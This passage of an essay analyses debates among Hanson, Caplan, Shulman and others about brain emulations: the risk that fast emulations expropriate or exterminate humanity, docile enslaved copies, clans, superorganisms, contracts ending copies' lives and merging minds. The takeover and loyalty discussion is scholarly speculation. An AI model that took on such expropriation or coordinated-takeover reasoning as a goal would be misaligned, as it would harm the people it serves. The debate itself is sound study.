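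In *The Age of Em*, Hanson compared ordinary humans to today's retirees, whose property is fairly safe because everyone relies on the same legal and financial system and many workers have social ties to retirees. Caplan objected in *What's Wrong in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em* (2016) that fast emulations live through millennia in one human year. He calculated that even if each generation of emulations had only a 0.5% chance of expropriating humanity, the risk per human year would be around 40%.

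That figure corresponds to about a hundred generations, each with the same independent risk. It would be lower if some emulation societies were much more stable than others. Suppose half of the possible societies have a 1% risk per generation and the rest have none. The average risk at the start is still 0.5%, but the chance of expropriation over a hundred generations falls to about 32%, because a society that has lasted fifty generations is more likely to be one of the safe ones.

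Hanson did not think his analogies ruled out disaster. In *Caplan on Age of Em*, he replied that he had offered only "a reasonable hope", not a guarantee. After the two men debated in October 2016, Caplan reported on Econlib that Hanson saw a 30% chance of emulations exterminating humankind within a year of their creation. Hanson commented under the post that he had meant to say at most 30%.

### Caplan's docile slaves

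Caplan didn't expect that disaster, because he thought the emulations would be too docile to revolt. In July 2016, he argued that most people wouldn't regard emulations as human, so the law wouldn't either. Humans would decide at the start which brains to copy and what circumstances the copies woke up in. With no moral or legal barrier, an owner's only selfish reason not to treat workers as slaves would be uncertainty about their abilities, especially if he could select docile personalities. Copying would remove much of that uncertainty, because he could run a few dozen copies with life-or-death incentives, see what they achieved, and punish later copies who did less. As the economy grew, treating them kindly would only become more expensive.

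Caplan's most original point is about information. He noted that a slave owner who threatens to execute everyone below the 90th percentile of output has to kill 90% of his workforce. Owners of human slaves therefore often combined threats with rewards. An owner of emulations would know what one copy of Ruth could do because he had just watched another copy do it. If he copied docile people, as Caplan argued in *Robin's Turing Test*, he would also save the expense of frightening slaves into compliance.

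Hanson challenged Caplan to check five random pages of the book, and Caplan did so on Econlib. He wrote that robot-like emulations would have no reason to form clans, because they would belong to their owners' teams: "Humans own ems, ems own nothing." The copies would still be clans by Hanson's definition, so Caplan was in effect denying that clans would have loyalties, property or decisions of their own. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson counted half of the 12 disagreements Caplan found as depending on emulations being robot-like.

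On personality, Hanson argued that employers would copy the most productive people, and that the most productive people he knew were nothing like robots. He asked Caplan to name some who were. In *Alexander on Age of Em*, he gave the example of the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, who has a demanding full-time job and still writes long, careful essays. Hanson argued that a wandering mind can notice hidden problems and opportunities, and that workers who focus only on the immediate task often lose out to colleagues who also manage relationships and office politics. He did expect some change in Caplan's direction. American, French and German men worked 68 to 75 hours a week between about 1820 and 1850, and people in rich countries now accept more ranking and dominance at work than foragers would have.

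These examples are less decisive than Hanson suggests, because today's most productive people can usually choose their work and leave a bad employer. Some of them might be much less useful to someone who owned them. Alexander writes his essays because he wants to, and an owner might want different work from him.

In *The Future of Slavery*, Hanson answered Caplan by reviewing the economic literature on slavery. He distinguished full control, in which the owner dictates actions and threatens pain, from arrangements that leave the worker more freedom. Full control suited rowing galleys, mining silver and picking cotton. Slaves in complex jobs more often decided the details of their work and kept some of what they earned, because their motivation mattered and they had more chances for sabotage. A worker in debt owes money but mostly chooses her own job and home. Hanson expected most emulations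 to have complex jobs, for which he thought "debt should be good enough".

Hanson also argued that slaves had usually been a minority, and put them at about 10% of the population in both the Roman Empire and the American South. The figure for the South is much too low, since about a third of the people in the slave states were enslaved in 1860. Even a correct figure would be of little use for predicting how common slavery would be among emulations, because, as Hanson observed, if slavery were legal and someone enslaved even one productive emulation, copies of that emulation could fill a whole sector of the economy.

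The evidence that docility makes workers more valuable is mixed. Hanson found that psychologists associate passivity most strongly with neuroticism, which tends to make workers less productive. He found no data on how slave buyers valued docility, but he reported that buyers in the American South paid more when the seller guaranteed that a slave would not run away, which suggests that they valued obedience.

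Hanson has a better argument, which is that enslaving a worker gains little when wages are near subsistence. Suppose a free Ruth produces $13,200 of work a year, costs $12,000 to run and keeps the difference. Someone who enslaves her gains at most $1,200 a year. If resentment cuts her output by more than 9%, or if guarding her costs more than $1,200, he would do better to rent her a machine. A commenter under Hanson's post made the same point with a surplus of 0.1%, which almost any monitoring would use up. Caplan can reply that a docile Ruth would feel no resentment and need no guard. But she might also work for $12,000 if she were free, in which case owning her would bring in no extra money.

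Hanson also pointed out in *Caplan Debate Status* that the first scans would destroy the brain, so the first people scanned would either be volunteers who expected decent treatment or be killed against their will. Volunteers would have some bargaining power at the beginning, when each scan needs a willing person, but their copies would have much less afterwards unless a court would enforce the promises of decent treatment. The dispute therefore depends again on Caplan's first premise, about how the law would treat emulations. Caplan expected people to care less about emulations than about other mammals, and to treat them more like characters in a video game. Hanson said only that this was uncertain.

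### Who gives the orders

If Hanson is right, a lender can take back an Alice's machine but can't tell her how to spend her working day. She decides that herself, within the limits set by her debts and her contracts with her clan. If the clan owns the machines, it also decides when she has to stop. She might have more influence over that decision than over one made by Google, but she would be only one member among millions.

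Shulman's argument makes legal title less important. If the Alices can act together and get control of the hardware, they control themselves, whatever their contracts say. Otherwise, control belongs to whoever can disable them or shape their motives, which may be a government rather than a lender. In a superorganism, shared aims would guide each copy's decisions, and whoever chose the original saved state would have had the most influence over those aims.

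In Caplan's scenario, owners have complete command of their copies, which he thought would make humans "fabulously rich and safe." Docility might well protect owners from their workers, but a firm or government with ten million docile copies could still order them to attack its rivals, which is the use of obedience that Shulman feared. Thieves would also have more reason to steal such copies, because a docile emulation might work for whoever controlled her machine.

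## Clans inside firms, cities and politics

In *The Age of Em*, most emulations deal with banks, employers and governments through their clans, and a fairly small number of clans earn most of the wages. Hanson expects clans to serve as units of finance, liability, politics, wage bargaining and consumer purchasing. Caplan instead thought owners would command their copies directly, leaving clans with nothing to do.

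### What a clan does for its members

A clan can learn about all its members by watching a few. If one Ruth, the emulated contract lawyer, finds a new virtual office distracting, other Ruths probably will too, so she can test it for a million of them. In a passage of the book that Econlib quotes, Hanson says clans that buy collectively are better-informed consumers, and that such consumers tend to be less attached to brands.

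Hanson also imagines clans coaching their members through a voice in the head, using statistics from similar copies. Suppose 400 Ruths have moved from drafting contracts to negotiating them, and 300 asked to move back within a year. The next Ruth would learn more from that than from a survey of human lawyers, because the 400 share her temperament and talents. The figures could still mislead her if most of the 400 moved to escape bad managers. Hanson adds that teams may develop their own cultures, so what suited a Ruth in one team may not suit a Ruth in another.

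### Vouching and joint liability

A new copy has no work record, so an employer has to rely on her clan's reputation, which gives the clan a reason to stop her from cheating. Hanson also expects clans to buy stakes in the firms that employ their members. He thinks the resulting trust would let firms use distinctive ways of working and let workers concentrate on being useful instead of gaming the firm's evaluations.

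A clan can go further and accept liability for its members' debts. Suppose that one in 20 Ruths who borrow $50,000 to train in shipping law defaults and repays nothing. The bank loses an average of $2,500 per loan, which it must recover through interest. If the clan guarantees the loans, the bank can drop that charge, but the clan now bears the same loss. The clan gains only if it can prevent defaults more cheaply than the bank could. If $500 of checking per loan cuts the default rate to one in 100, the average loss falls to $500, and the clan saves $1,500 per loan after paying for the checks.

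Other Ruths would be good at this checking because they know which excuses they would make themselves. But in a clan of 1,000, a default costs each member $50, so no Ruth would spend $500 of her own money to prevent one. The clan needs to hire an inspector and fund her through a levy on members.

The guarantee is also weakest when lenders most need it. If demand for shipping lawyers collapses and 300 of the 1,000 Ruths default together, each of the others owes over $21,000, more than a year's pay, and some of them may be out of work too. A cautious lender would want several clans to back one another.

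Imperial China relied on a similar kind of liability. *The costs and benefits of clan culture* (Chen, Fisman and colleagues) describes how the government made clans register their members and held them collectively responsible for disciplining lawbreakers. According to Wilbur (1978), clan leaders in Chinese villages answered to those above them for every member's conduct, so they called offenders to account quickly. The leaders could use force, but members' fear of losing "face" was more effective. That fear might be weaker among emulations who seldom meet their relatives.

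Hanson expects emulations to keep reliable records of who was copied from whom, which would make clan membership easier to establish than it was among Chinese clans. Some Chinese clans from different places joined together because they shared a surname and wanted the power that came with size. Chen and colleagues report that swindlers with the right surname went from village to village collecting money for a shared temple and kept some of it.

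Joint liability reduces members' freedom. In a review of a book on clan rule by the legal historian Mark Weiner, Bayesian Investor Blog (2014) explains that kin groups have to answer for their members where courts and police are ineffective, which rules out some individual rights that people now take for granted. A clan that has to repay Ruth's loans will want to read her accounts and veto her riskier plans. But Hanson expects emulations to have law courts, so if Ruth disliked the supervision, she could perhaps borrow on her own and pay higher interest.

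### Why a firm is not a clan

A firm staffed entirely by copies of Ruth, a contract lawyer, might have little trouble with trust, but its accountants would also be copies of Ruth. Even if she were, by remarkable luck, as good at accounting as the best person in 1,000, she would produce less than half as much as the best accountant, on the assumptions Hanson used to compare the best worker in ten billion with the median. The firm would have to save a great deal through better cooperation to make up for that, as it would in every other job outside Ruth's field.

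Hanson therefore expects members of a work team to be alike in age and other social categories but to differ in thinking style and sources of information. According to Reason, firms may draw a team's members from whichever clans work best together, then copy an especially successful team whole as many times as they need. A firm today can hire a few people away from a successful rival, but it can't duplicate a team that works well. Hanson thinks copying teams should help productive firms displace weaker ones much faster.

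If a firm makes 200 copies of a team containing Ruth, Tom and members of three other clans, it gets 1,000 workers, 200 from each clan. In what Hanson calls mass labour markets, where employers want many workers of the same kind, such a team starts together, almost never breaks up, and ends or retires together. Its members mostly socialise with one another. In niche markets, colleagues coordinate less about when to start and retire. Large clans are more likely to serve mass markets because a clan that supplies a fifth of a 50-million-worker market must have at least ten million members.

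Each of the 200 Ruths works with a Tom every day and may never meet another Ruth. Hanson thinks that clans bond better if their members avoid meeting directly, and that social life is simpler when each setting has only one member of each clan. In a passage quoted on Econlib, he compares a member of a large clan among other clans to an expatriate who knows there is a whole "planet" of people like her to talk to or ask for help. He expects her to feel secure in that identity and so put most of her personal energy into her job and team.

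This arrangement gives firms some protection from clans. A Ruth who cheats her team for her clan's benefit betrays the people she expects to retire with. The protection is weaker in niche jobs, where she shares less of her future with her colleagues.

### Favouring one's own copies

Hanson expects nepotism among copies to be a bigger problem than family nepotism is now. A manager today may find a job for an idle nephew, but a Ruth in charge of a legal department could fill all 300 posts with qualified Ruths. Wrongdoing would be hard to prove because her clan may be the best at most of the work. The firm loses when she gives a negotiating job to another Ruth even though Tom would do it 10% better.

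Hotho's *Coping with Favoritism* used a factorial survey, in which respondents judge hypothetical cases whose details vary systematically, to study how clan ties affect recruitment in Kazakhstan. A tie to the applicant affected how managers coped with the expectation that they would favour their own clan, but their ways of coping had surprisingly little connection with their hiring decisions. A firm worried about a manager's favouritism should therefore check whom she hires rather than rely on how she says she handles requests from relatives.

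Research on family firms suggests that owners' favouritism is easier to control than to abolish. In *Beware Extended Family*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson quotes a study of 124 management changes in Canadian family-controlled firms. Share prices fell by 3.2% over three days when a relative took over, but did not fall significantly when anyone else did. The fall reflects investors' expectations rather than the successors' performance. Another study he quotes found that public companies were most valuable when independent directors balanced the founding family's representatives. Companies where the family kept its ownership and faced few independent directors did significantly worse than non-family firms. A firm part-owned by Ruth's clan might likewise do well if directors from other clans could outvote it.

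Favouritism also makes expert advice less reliable. Suppose a city asks an engineer whether it should buy a cooling system that her clan designed. Asking an engineer from another clan may not help, because if five clans supply nearly all the cooling engineers, each may have a system to sell. Hanson expects emulations to rely less on abstract professional experts for this reason. He also suggests that governments use decision markets, in which speculators bet on what would happen if the government chose each option. An engineer who bets on her relatives' system loses money if the city buys it and it fails, and rival engineers can profit by betting against her.

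### Clans as voting blocs

Hanson thinks that giving every emulation one vote would work badly. A Ruth who runs at a thousandth of human speed costs only about $12 a year, so her clan could add a million voters for $12 million a year. He considers speed-weighted voting more feasible. If each slow Ruth had a thousandth of a vote, a million of them would have 1,000 votes in total, the same as 1,000 Ruths at human speed, who would also cost $12 million a year. A clan could still gain votes by making copies, but it would save nothing by making slow ones. Officials would have to monitor everybody's speed, which Hanson concedes is intrusive.

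Clans that vote as blocs would also bargain with one another. Suppose three clans of equal size divide $90 million of city contracts by majority vote. Ruth's clan and Tom's clan agree to take $45 million each. The third clan then offers Tom's clan $50 million and keeps $40 million for itself. Ruth's clan, which now has nothing, offers the third clan an even split, which leaves Tom's clan out. Whatever the division, two of the clans can do better by agreeing on a different one.

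Hanson thinks shifting coalitions of clans may dominate the politics of firms and cities, which would then spend heavily on lobbying and on adjusting to each change of policy. Ordinary voters can also get caught in a cycle of shifting coalitions, but millions of separate people have a harder time renegotiating than clans do.

A city could limit the share of votes or offices that any one clan may hold. With a limit of 10%, a majority would need at least six clans. The limit would make majority coalitions harder to form but would not ensure that they last.

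Hanson describes other institutions that could leave coalitions less to bargain over. Cities might allocate land and utilities through combinatorial auctions, which let a firm bid for a site, power and cooling as a package. He favours these auctions partly because they avoid the lobbying common in centralised organisations. Emulations might also leave some decisions to juries of randomly chosen voters, whose votes a coalition could not secure in advance. A clan with a third of the population would still have a majority on about one in fifteen twelve-member juries, so the city could exclude clans with a stake in the decision.

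*Rules*, the book's chapter on law, says that courts may have to work harder to keep coalitions out of legal decisions, because clans may form them even more effectively than families do. It suggests that some existing rules already serve this purpose, including those against hearsay and against statistical inferences from the groups people belong to. The rule on statistics would be hard to apply to copies. If 5% of a clan's copies have defrauded a client when given the chance, that is better evidence about the copy on trial than most group statistics are about a human. Admitting this evidence may punish the copy for what other clan members did, but excluding it would mean ignoring information that every employer would use.

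### Cooperation against specialisation

In *Cooperate or Specialize*, a post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson gives a more general reason to expect firms and cities to limit clans. He writes that futurists get excited about new ways to cooperate in games like the prisoner's dilemma. For example, AIs might show each other their source code, or clans of copies might "super-cooperate". He argues that people already have decent ways to cooperate, such as talking and reputation, and have largely given up a stronger one.

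In farming societies, families that lived, worked and intermarried over many generations could cooperate closely. Industrial work required people to move house, change jobs and deal fairly with colleagues from other families. Strong families discouraged this, so industrial societies suppressed them and gained more from flexibility and specialisation than they lost in cooperation. Hanson expects emulation societies to suppress clans in the same way. He argues that prisoner's-dilemma failures to cooperate are only a tiny fraction of what can go wrong in a modern economy.

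A reader objected that specialists can still cooperate, as the hand does with the eye. A clan could train some copies of Ruth as accountants and others as engineers, and they might cooperate very well. But the accounting example suggests that the clan would have to give up a great deal of talent to do this.

A harder problem for Hanson's argument is that competition among clans may do nothing to weaken them. Hanson's *Beware Extended Family* concludes that strong families tend to be good for their members but bad for the world. It quotes research by the economists Alesina and Giuliano, who found that people with stronger family ties are happier and healthier, though the coefficients are at most 0.08 of a standard deviation, and that countries with stronger ties are poorer on average. If clans are similar, every Ruth will want a strong clan even if everybody would be better off with weaker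 ones. Governments might weaken clans, as might firms that profit from hiring other clans' best workers. According to Cato Unbound's introduction to his argument, Weiner thinks clans return unless the state is strong enough to break their power.

### Clans and cities in China and Europe

*The Clan and the City* (Greif and Tabellini, 2011) compares two ways of providing services such as defence, schooling and poor relief. In China, clans did much of this from the Song dynasty onwards, while in pre-modern Europe self-governing cities did it, with citizens from many families. Greif and Tabellini argue that clans spend less on enforcement because people feel stronger obligations to them, but that cities can draw on a larger and more varied population.

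In their model, each person chooses to live in the clan or the city and then decides whether to contribute to its public services. With illustrative numbers, everyone has 100 coins and a contribution costs 30. A "clannish" person gets satisfaction worth 40 coins from contributing to the clan and none from contributing to the city, while a "generalist" gets 15 from contributing to whichever she lives in. The city catches a fifth of those who don't pay and takes all 100 coins, an expected loss of 20. A generalist in the city therefore pays, because 15 plus 20 is more than 30, but a clannish person there doesn't. In the clan, which has no enforcement, the clannish pay and the generalists don't. The amount available for public services is

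clan: *g* = *τx*

city: *g* = *τMy* − *e*

Here *τ* is one contribution, *x* is the fraction of each family that is clannish and lives in the clan, *y* is the fraction that is generalist and lives in the city, *M* is the number of families, and *e* is the cost of enforcement. Every family has a size of 1, so a clan can collect at most *τ*. Since *e* is at least *τ*, enforcement would use up everything a clan raised.

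Greif and Tabellini then let values change over time. Cooperation within clans strengthens clan loyalty, and cooperation within cities strengthens obligations to people in general. Two otherwise identical societies can therefore diverge if one starts with more clannish people. Consistent with this, early cities were much more widespread in the parts of Europe with weak family ties, and Chinese counties with stronger clans are less urbanised today. But both findings are correlations, and city life might itself weaken families. Clans also re-emerged in China after the 1978 reforms, despite decades of Communist hostility, so they might be hard to suppress in a city of emulations.

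The model gives less support to Hanson's conclusion when clan members are copies rather than relatives. A clan of a million copies is as large as a city and could easily fund effective policing while keeping its members' strong loyalty. The city would lose its advantage of scale and keep only the benefits of variety. Those benefits may be large, as they are for Hanson's mixed teams, but his argument would then rest almost entirely on specialisation.

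Enke (2017), in *Kinship Systems, Cooperation and the Evolution of Culture*, measured how tightly kinship was organised in past societies and found that societies with loose ancestral kinship ties trust and cooperate more broadly. Ermisch, Gambetta and colleagues tested whether strong family ties cause distrust by running an online trust game with two sets of payoffs, one designed to encourage trust and one to discourage it. People with strong family ties trusted strangers less, but only when the payoffs encouraged trust. This comparison ruled out the possibility that distrustful people simply end up in close families. They concluded that strong family ties stunt the development of trust in strangers.

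An emulated adult would have developed her attitude to strangers before she was copied. If the first people scanned come from societies with weak family ties, their copies will start out willing to deal fairly with other clans. They might become more clannish later, but that would be because they needed strangers less, even though they had learned to trust them.

Chen and colleagues tested how strong clans affected Chinese counties in two crises. They combined four indicators of clan strength (ancestral halls, genealogical records, suitability for rice and location in the south) into an index. In 1955 and 1956, the government made farmers surrender their livestock to collectives for little compensation, and many farmers killed their animals for food instead. Areas with strong clans largely avoided this loss. But more people died in those areas during the famine of 1959 to 1961, although reported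 grain output there was at least as high as elsewhere.

The famine result is only marginally significant in most of their analyses, and Cao and colleagues had found the opposite. Chen and colleagues favour the explanation that clan leaders made members obey the state by giving up first their livestock and later their grain. They report tentative evidence from 19 provinces that the state took more grain where clans were strong. Other explanations are possible, such as conflict between clans that the government had put into the same commune.

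If they are right, whoever controls a clan's leaders can use the clan's ability to discipline its members. If a city holds Ruth's clan liable for her conduct, the clan's managers have a reason to make her comply, even with a disastrous policy. A manager who is also a Ruth might be more sympathetic than a village elder, but she would still want to keep her position.

Haldén argues in *Family Power* that European and Ottoman rulers were partners of elite families, and that political systems able to embed kin groups generally became durable and powerful. He therefore rejects the idea that successful states had to fight kin groups. Following these rulers' example, a city might give its largest clans a formal share in government rather than try to break them up. However, Haldén is writing about nobles and royal houses, and rulers could work with such families while ordinary villagers' clans declined.

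Hanson blames strong families for restricting movement, but this would hardly be a problem for copies. A farming family lost a worker when a son left for the city, but if a distant firm wants a Ruth, an operator can make another and leave the first where she is. However, families mix through marriage, and *Beware Extended Family* quotes the view that the Catholic Church weakened Europe's extended families by forbidding marriage even between distant cousins. A marriage rule would not weaken Ruth's clan in the same way, because her copies stay just as closely related to her whomever they marry.

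## Whether shared values coordinate better than contracts

Hanson's belief that modern economies gain more from flexibility than from close cooperation also shaped his answer to Shulman. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, posted in October 2011, he found two arguments in Shulman's paper, a general one about evolution and a narrower one about emulations.

As Hanson reconstructs the general argument, groups gain enormously by coordinating, shared values make coordination easier, and sharing values takes little effort. Evolution should then favour larger and larger groups with the same values, whatever their members are made of. Hanson guessed that Shulman thought of a mind's values as a small file. On that view, working out how to achieve the values might take great effort, but storing the same file in every part of a large system is no harder than storing different ones. The narrower argument is that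 unity is especially easy and profitable for emulations, because an operator can test copies of one loyal person, replace them before they drift, and get more work out of them.

Hanson agreed that coordination can bring huge gains, particularly in war, but he doubted that sharing values was easy or that coordination required much value sharing.

### What unity costs

Hanson observed that successful systems in biology and in human organisations often enforce loyalty on a small scale but achieve much less of it on a large one. The parts of an animal's brain pursue the same ends more consistently than the members of its family do, and a firm is more united than a nation. If sharing values were as easy as storing a file, large groups ought to be as united as small ones.

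Copying removes one cause of this pattern. A nation has to unite people who started with different genes, upbringings and interests, but every copy of Ruth, the emulated contract lawyer, starts with the same aims. The pattern is therefore better evidence about copies that have worked apart for years than about new ones.

Hanson also questioned whether anyone could separate a mind's values from the rest of it. Suppose one Ruth negotiates with shipping companies for five years and comes to distrust them. This makes her better at her job but also leads her to oppose the clan's plan to buy a shipping company. It is hard to say whether she has acquired a skill or a new value, and an operator could not remove one and leave the other. Regular contact with other Ruths would slow this kind of change, though reading her reports would not give them the same experience as five years of negotiating.

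Hanson added that evolution and culture have long shaped human minds for loyal teamwork, so making people even more loyal would probably reduce something else, such as mental agility. He did not estimate how large that reduction would be. Human loyalty may also have stopped increasing because very loyal people lost out to teammates who took advantage of them. Copies of a loyal person would have less to fear from one another, so they might be able to become more loyal without becoming less agile.

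A commenter on Hanson's post thought that the members of a superorganism need to share only one value, which is putting the group's needs, as its leaders express them, above their own lives. They could disagree about everything else. That would make a superorganism easier to assemble, because a Ruth who distrusts shipping companies could still accept the decision to buy one. But the group would then depend entirely on its leaders, whose own values could drift.

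Checking for drift could also be expensive, as Hanson warned. The cost depends on how many different minds a group contains, and hardly at all on how many copies of each it runs. If all of a large clan's copies come from one saved state, three million staged bribes would cost about $4 million, which the clan can easily afford. But if a clan of a million has 1,000 specialisms, each with its own saved state, and the operator updates and retests every state monthly to the same standard, the tests cost about $50 billion a year, roughly four times as much as running the clan.

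### The same aim and different information

Hanson's most important objection was that "even perfect value matching is consistent with quite poor coordination." Suppose two Ruths both want their clan to win a client. One has just learned at lunch that the client hates fixed fees, while the other is in a meeting offering him one. Both are loyal and unselfish, but the second doesn't know what the first has learned.

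People with quite different values can coordinate well if the right information reaches them. Sotala (2009), in *Individualistic upload societies realistic?*, gives the example of an airliner's crew. When flight control tells the captain to change altitude, the other pilots hear the instruction and begin adjusting the aircraft before he finishes the call. If he misses a word, the co-pilot can repeat it. The crew manage this through training and a shared radio channel.

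Shared values solve one information problem, which is that people often have a reason to hide what they know. Dai (2019), in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, illustrates the problem with a monopolist who can't find out what each customer would pay. Dai was writing about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, but the point applies equally to emulations.

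Suppose one group of Ruths has built a program for searching contracts, and three other groups would gain $100,000, $60,000 and $30,000 from using it. If each group keeps its own profits, none will admit how much the program is worth to it. The owners earn the most by charging everyone $60,000. Two groups buy the program and the third doesn't, although letting it use the program would cost nothing. If all the groups care only about the clan's total, each reports its true gain and all three use the program. The clan then gains $190,000 instead of $160,000.

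Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied to Dai that a large organisation's plans can also be too big and complicated for workers to understand easily. He had found this at big companies even though he was not at odds with their aims. Explaining a whole plan to every worker might take more effort than the confusion wastes. Dai thought such losses were much smaller than those from conflicting interests, and Shah moved towards that view. Dai remained somewhat unsure because of Hanson's sentence about value matching. He had looked for a list by Hanson of the other things that affect coordination, and had asked Hanson, who had not answered.

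Economists have one candidate for that list. In 1945 Friedrich Hayek argued that no central planner could collect all the knowledge of particular times and places that good decisions require. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, turn this into a model of a headquarters and two local managers, who might each run a café. Central ownership is certain to be more efficient if

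*λ* > 1 + 3*α*

Here *λ* is the factor by which joint direction of the two cafés raises the return on a manager's effort, and *α* is the share of her effort's value that she could realise without headquarters. If she could realise a fifth of that value, central ownership is better whenever joint direction raises the return by more than 60%. But if only the manager can hold the local knowledge that makes her café valuable, she should own it instead.

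That reversal depends on self-interest. A manager who owns her café puts more effort into learning the neighbourhood's tastes because she keeps more of the gain if she falls out with headquarters. A Ruth who cared only about the clan's total would make the same effort whoever owned the café. She would still face Hayek's practical difficulty of getting her knowledge to whoever decides. A superorganism could avoid much of that difficulty by letting her decide, since she wants what headquarters wants, but her choices would sometimes clash with those made elsewhere.

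### Terms agreed before copying

Hanson thought superorganisms could get most of their gains more cheaply through property rights, contracts and trade. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, he pointed out that farmers have long faced starvation if their land didn't yield enough food, and that more efficient farmers often displaced them. Emulations have a further advantage, because they can agree to the terms of a copy's life before it exists. The copy starts with certain resources, and its life ends when it can no longer pay for its machine.

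This applies Hanson's general view that people can live together without wanting the same things. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, he credits trade, contracts, law and treaties with keeping the peace between people who look, talk and act differently. In his view, they need only know what behaviour to expect from each other and be able to translate each other's languages. In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), Assadi reasons similarly that AI systems will probably respect human property if they depend on the same property system.

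Contracts can also secure some loyalty. The philosopher David Chalmers suggested that, ideally, people would build AI systems with good values and be able to prove that those systems and all their successors would keep them. Hanson answered in *Chalmers Reply #2* that it would be easier and safer for older generations to pay younger ones to preserve particular loyalties, and to enforce those contracts. Ruth's clan could likewise pay a yearly bonus to copies that still support its charities, whether or not they have changed their minds about anything else.

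Suppose a company has 24 hours to check 2,400 leases before it buys a chain of shops. Each lease takes an hour, and the company can rent 100 machines. At $12,000 a year per machine, the rent for the day comes to about $3,300.

If Ruth's copies form a superorganism, the operator starts 100 of them from a rested saved state, deletes them after an hour, and repeats this 23 times. The clan collects the fee, and each copy stops because she wants the clan to do well and knows that a fresh Ruth will get more done in the next hour.

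Under Hanson's arrangement, Ruth signs a contract before the operator copies her. Each copy will own one hour of machine time and receive $2 for a finished lease. A copy who isn't ready to stop can use the $2 to buy nearly an hour and a half on another machine. The payments add $4,800 to the cost of the job, though competition would lower them if other lawyers were willing to sign for less.

The two groups may behave differently when something unexpected happens. Suppose that after 50 minutes a copy notices that the landlord's signature looks forged, which might affect 300 other leases. A member of the superorganism drops her own lease and warns the others if that serves the clan best. A copy who works for $2 a lease loses her pay by doing so, unless the contract covers such a case. The client could offer a bonus for warnings, but then some copies might report signatures that look normal.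 An honest Ruth might give the warning anyway, but she would do so because of her conscience rather than the contract.

### What each needs from courts and police

A contract that ends a copy's life needs a court willing to enforce it. The court would have to decide that a promise Ruth made before copying binds a copy who has since changed her mind, and that switching off the machine is repossession rather than murder. The copies also need legal protection. If the machine's owner secretly runs a copy for a month instead of an hour, the copy is in no position to sue, so her clan or the police would have to find out and act for her.

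A superorganism doesn't need a court to make its members stop or to keep them from copying themselves for private gain. Shulman thought this would matter most where legal enforcement is weak or unavailable, as with software piracy and political action. The superorganism still needs the law when it deals with outsiders, because the client might refuse to pay, and anyone with access to the rented machines might steal a copy of Ruth.

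Hanson made this last point in defence of contracts. Even very loyal copies need property rights to protect them from theft and enslavement by other emulations. Once a society has courts and police for that purpose, he argued, applying the same rules within a group of copies costs little more, and certainly less than creating strong shared values would.

That is reasonable for the cost of having a legal system, but less so for the cost of using it, which stays low for very short-lived copies only if almost all of them accept their ending peacefully. If one copy in 1,000 contests her ending and each case costs $1,000, the lease job produces two or three cases and the legal bill averages $2,400, nearly three-quarters of the rent. If only one copy in 100,000 objects, the average falls to $24.

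Hanson conceded that his scheme would select for people who accept such deals, but he thought it would take much less selection than devotion to a superorganism would. He is probably right where copies can save money or retire. But a copy who ends after an hour can only spend her $2 on more time or leave it to someone. If she keeps the bargain because the money will go to other Ruths, she already has some of the loyalty that contracts were supposed to make unnecessary. If she keeps the bargain only because the owner can switch her off, the arrangement rests on force. So when lives are very short, contracts work best among copies who already have some of a superorganism's loyalty.

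### Copies that learn different trades

A group that refreshes all its members from one saved state has trouble using what those members learn. As Hanson explained, copies adapt to the tasks they do, and there may be no easy way to merge their minds into one that has all their adaptations. The copy with the best average across all tasks may be much worse at each task than the copy that specialized in it.

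Suppose ten Ruths each spend a year learning a different branch of law. If the operator makes all later copies from the tax lawyer, the group loses nine years of learning, apart from whatever the others wrote down. Keeping all ten saved states preserves that learning but leaves the group with ten Ruths who have different experiences and perhaps different loyalties. Dai accepted a broader version of this trade-off for emulations. Assigning each task to the emulation that does it best produces a workforce with different values, which makes coordination harder, so he expected superorganisms of emulations to stay smaller than groups of AI copies.

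Speed offers a partial solution that Hanson doesn't consider in his reply. Running one Ruth at ten times human speed for a year costs about as much as running ten Ruths at human speed, and she can learn all ten branches one after another. The operator can then copy a single mind that knows all ten. But she will have aged ten subjective years, and Hanson expects minds to grow too inflexible to compete within a few subjective centuries, so she cannot learn hundreds of trades this way. Speed also doesn't help much if she has to learn from clients who think at human speed, because she will spend most of her ten years waiting for them to answer.

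The damage to innovation could be greater than the loss of existing skills. A Ruth who has worked in both shipping and tax might invent a contract that neither specialist would think of, and a group that keeps discarding what its members learn on the job would have fewer such people. But this objection is less serious if Hanson is right in his later book, *The Age of Em*, where he expects emulations' economic growth to depend less on innovation than ours does.

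### Joining two minds

If an operator could merge the shipping lawyer with the tax lawyer, the group could specialise and still return to one mind. *Coalescing Minds* (Sotala and Valpola, 2012) proposes ways to do something like this, by linking two brains so closely that each can eventually use whatever the other consciously knows. An economist linked to a physicist might then notice a connection between their fields that neither could have seen alone, because neither would have known what to ask the other.

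One of Sotala and Valpola's methods connects living brains directly. Between 200 and 250 million fibres connect the two halves of a human brain, and they thought that linking two people would take at least millions of connections, but implants at the time had about a hundred. Another method gives each person an exocortex, an artificial extension that learns to work with the brain, and then links the extensions. The method best suited to emulations starts with minds that already run as software. If one computer runs both Albert and Bob, connecting a neuron in Albert's brain to one in Bob's may be no different from connecting two neurons within Albert's.

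Once connected, minds would still need time to join. In the theory of attention that Sotala and Valpola use, each region of the cortex selects among competing interpretations of its input, and signals from other regions influence the choice. A region has to learn from experience what those signals mean. They expected a brain to need at least days, and more likely months or years, to grow together with an exocortex. After that, several streams of thought might run at once and store what they learn in the same neural connections.

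This suits copies that stay linked while they learn better than copies that have already learned separately. Suppose a connection in Ruth's brain has a strength of 5. Learning shipping law raises it to 7 in one copy, and learning tax law lowers it to 3 in the other. Averaging the two gives 5 again, and the merged Ruth may have lost what both copies learned. Real brains store knowledge across many connections, so the result need not be this bad, but the example shows why combining two trained brains is harder than combining two lists of facts.

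Copies would be easier to merge than strangers. Sotala had argued three years earlier that members of a copied family are "standardized", so once someone finds a way for two of them to share knowledge, the rest can soon use it. He also thought they could trust each other as much as they trust themselves. Sotala and Valpola cite Shulman's point that emulations willing to undergo experiments and deletion would help solve the technical problems. A superorganism needs merging more than other groups do, and these traits would make it unusually well placed to develop it.

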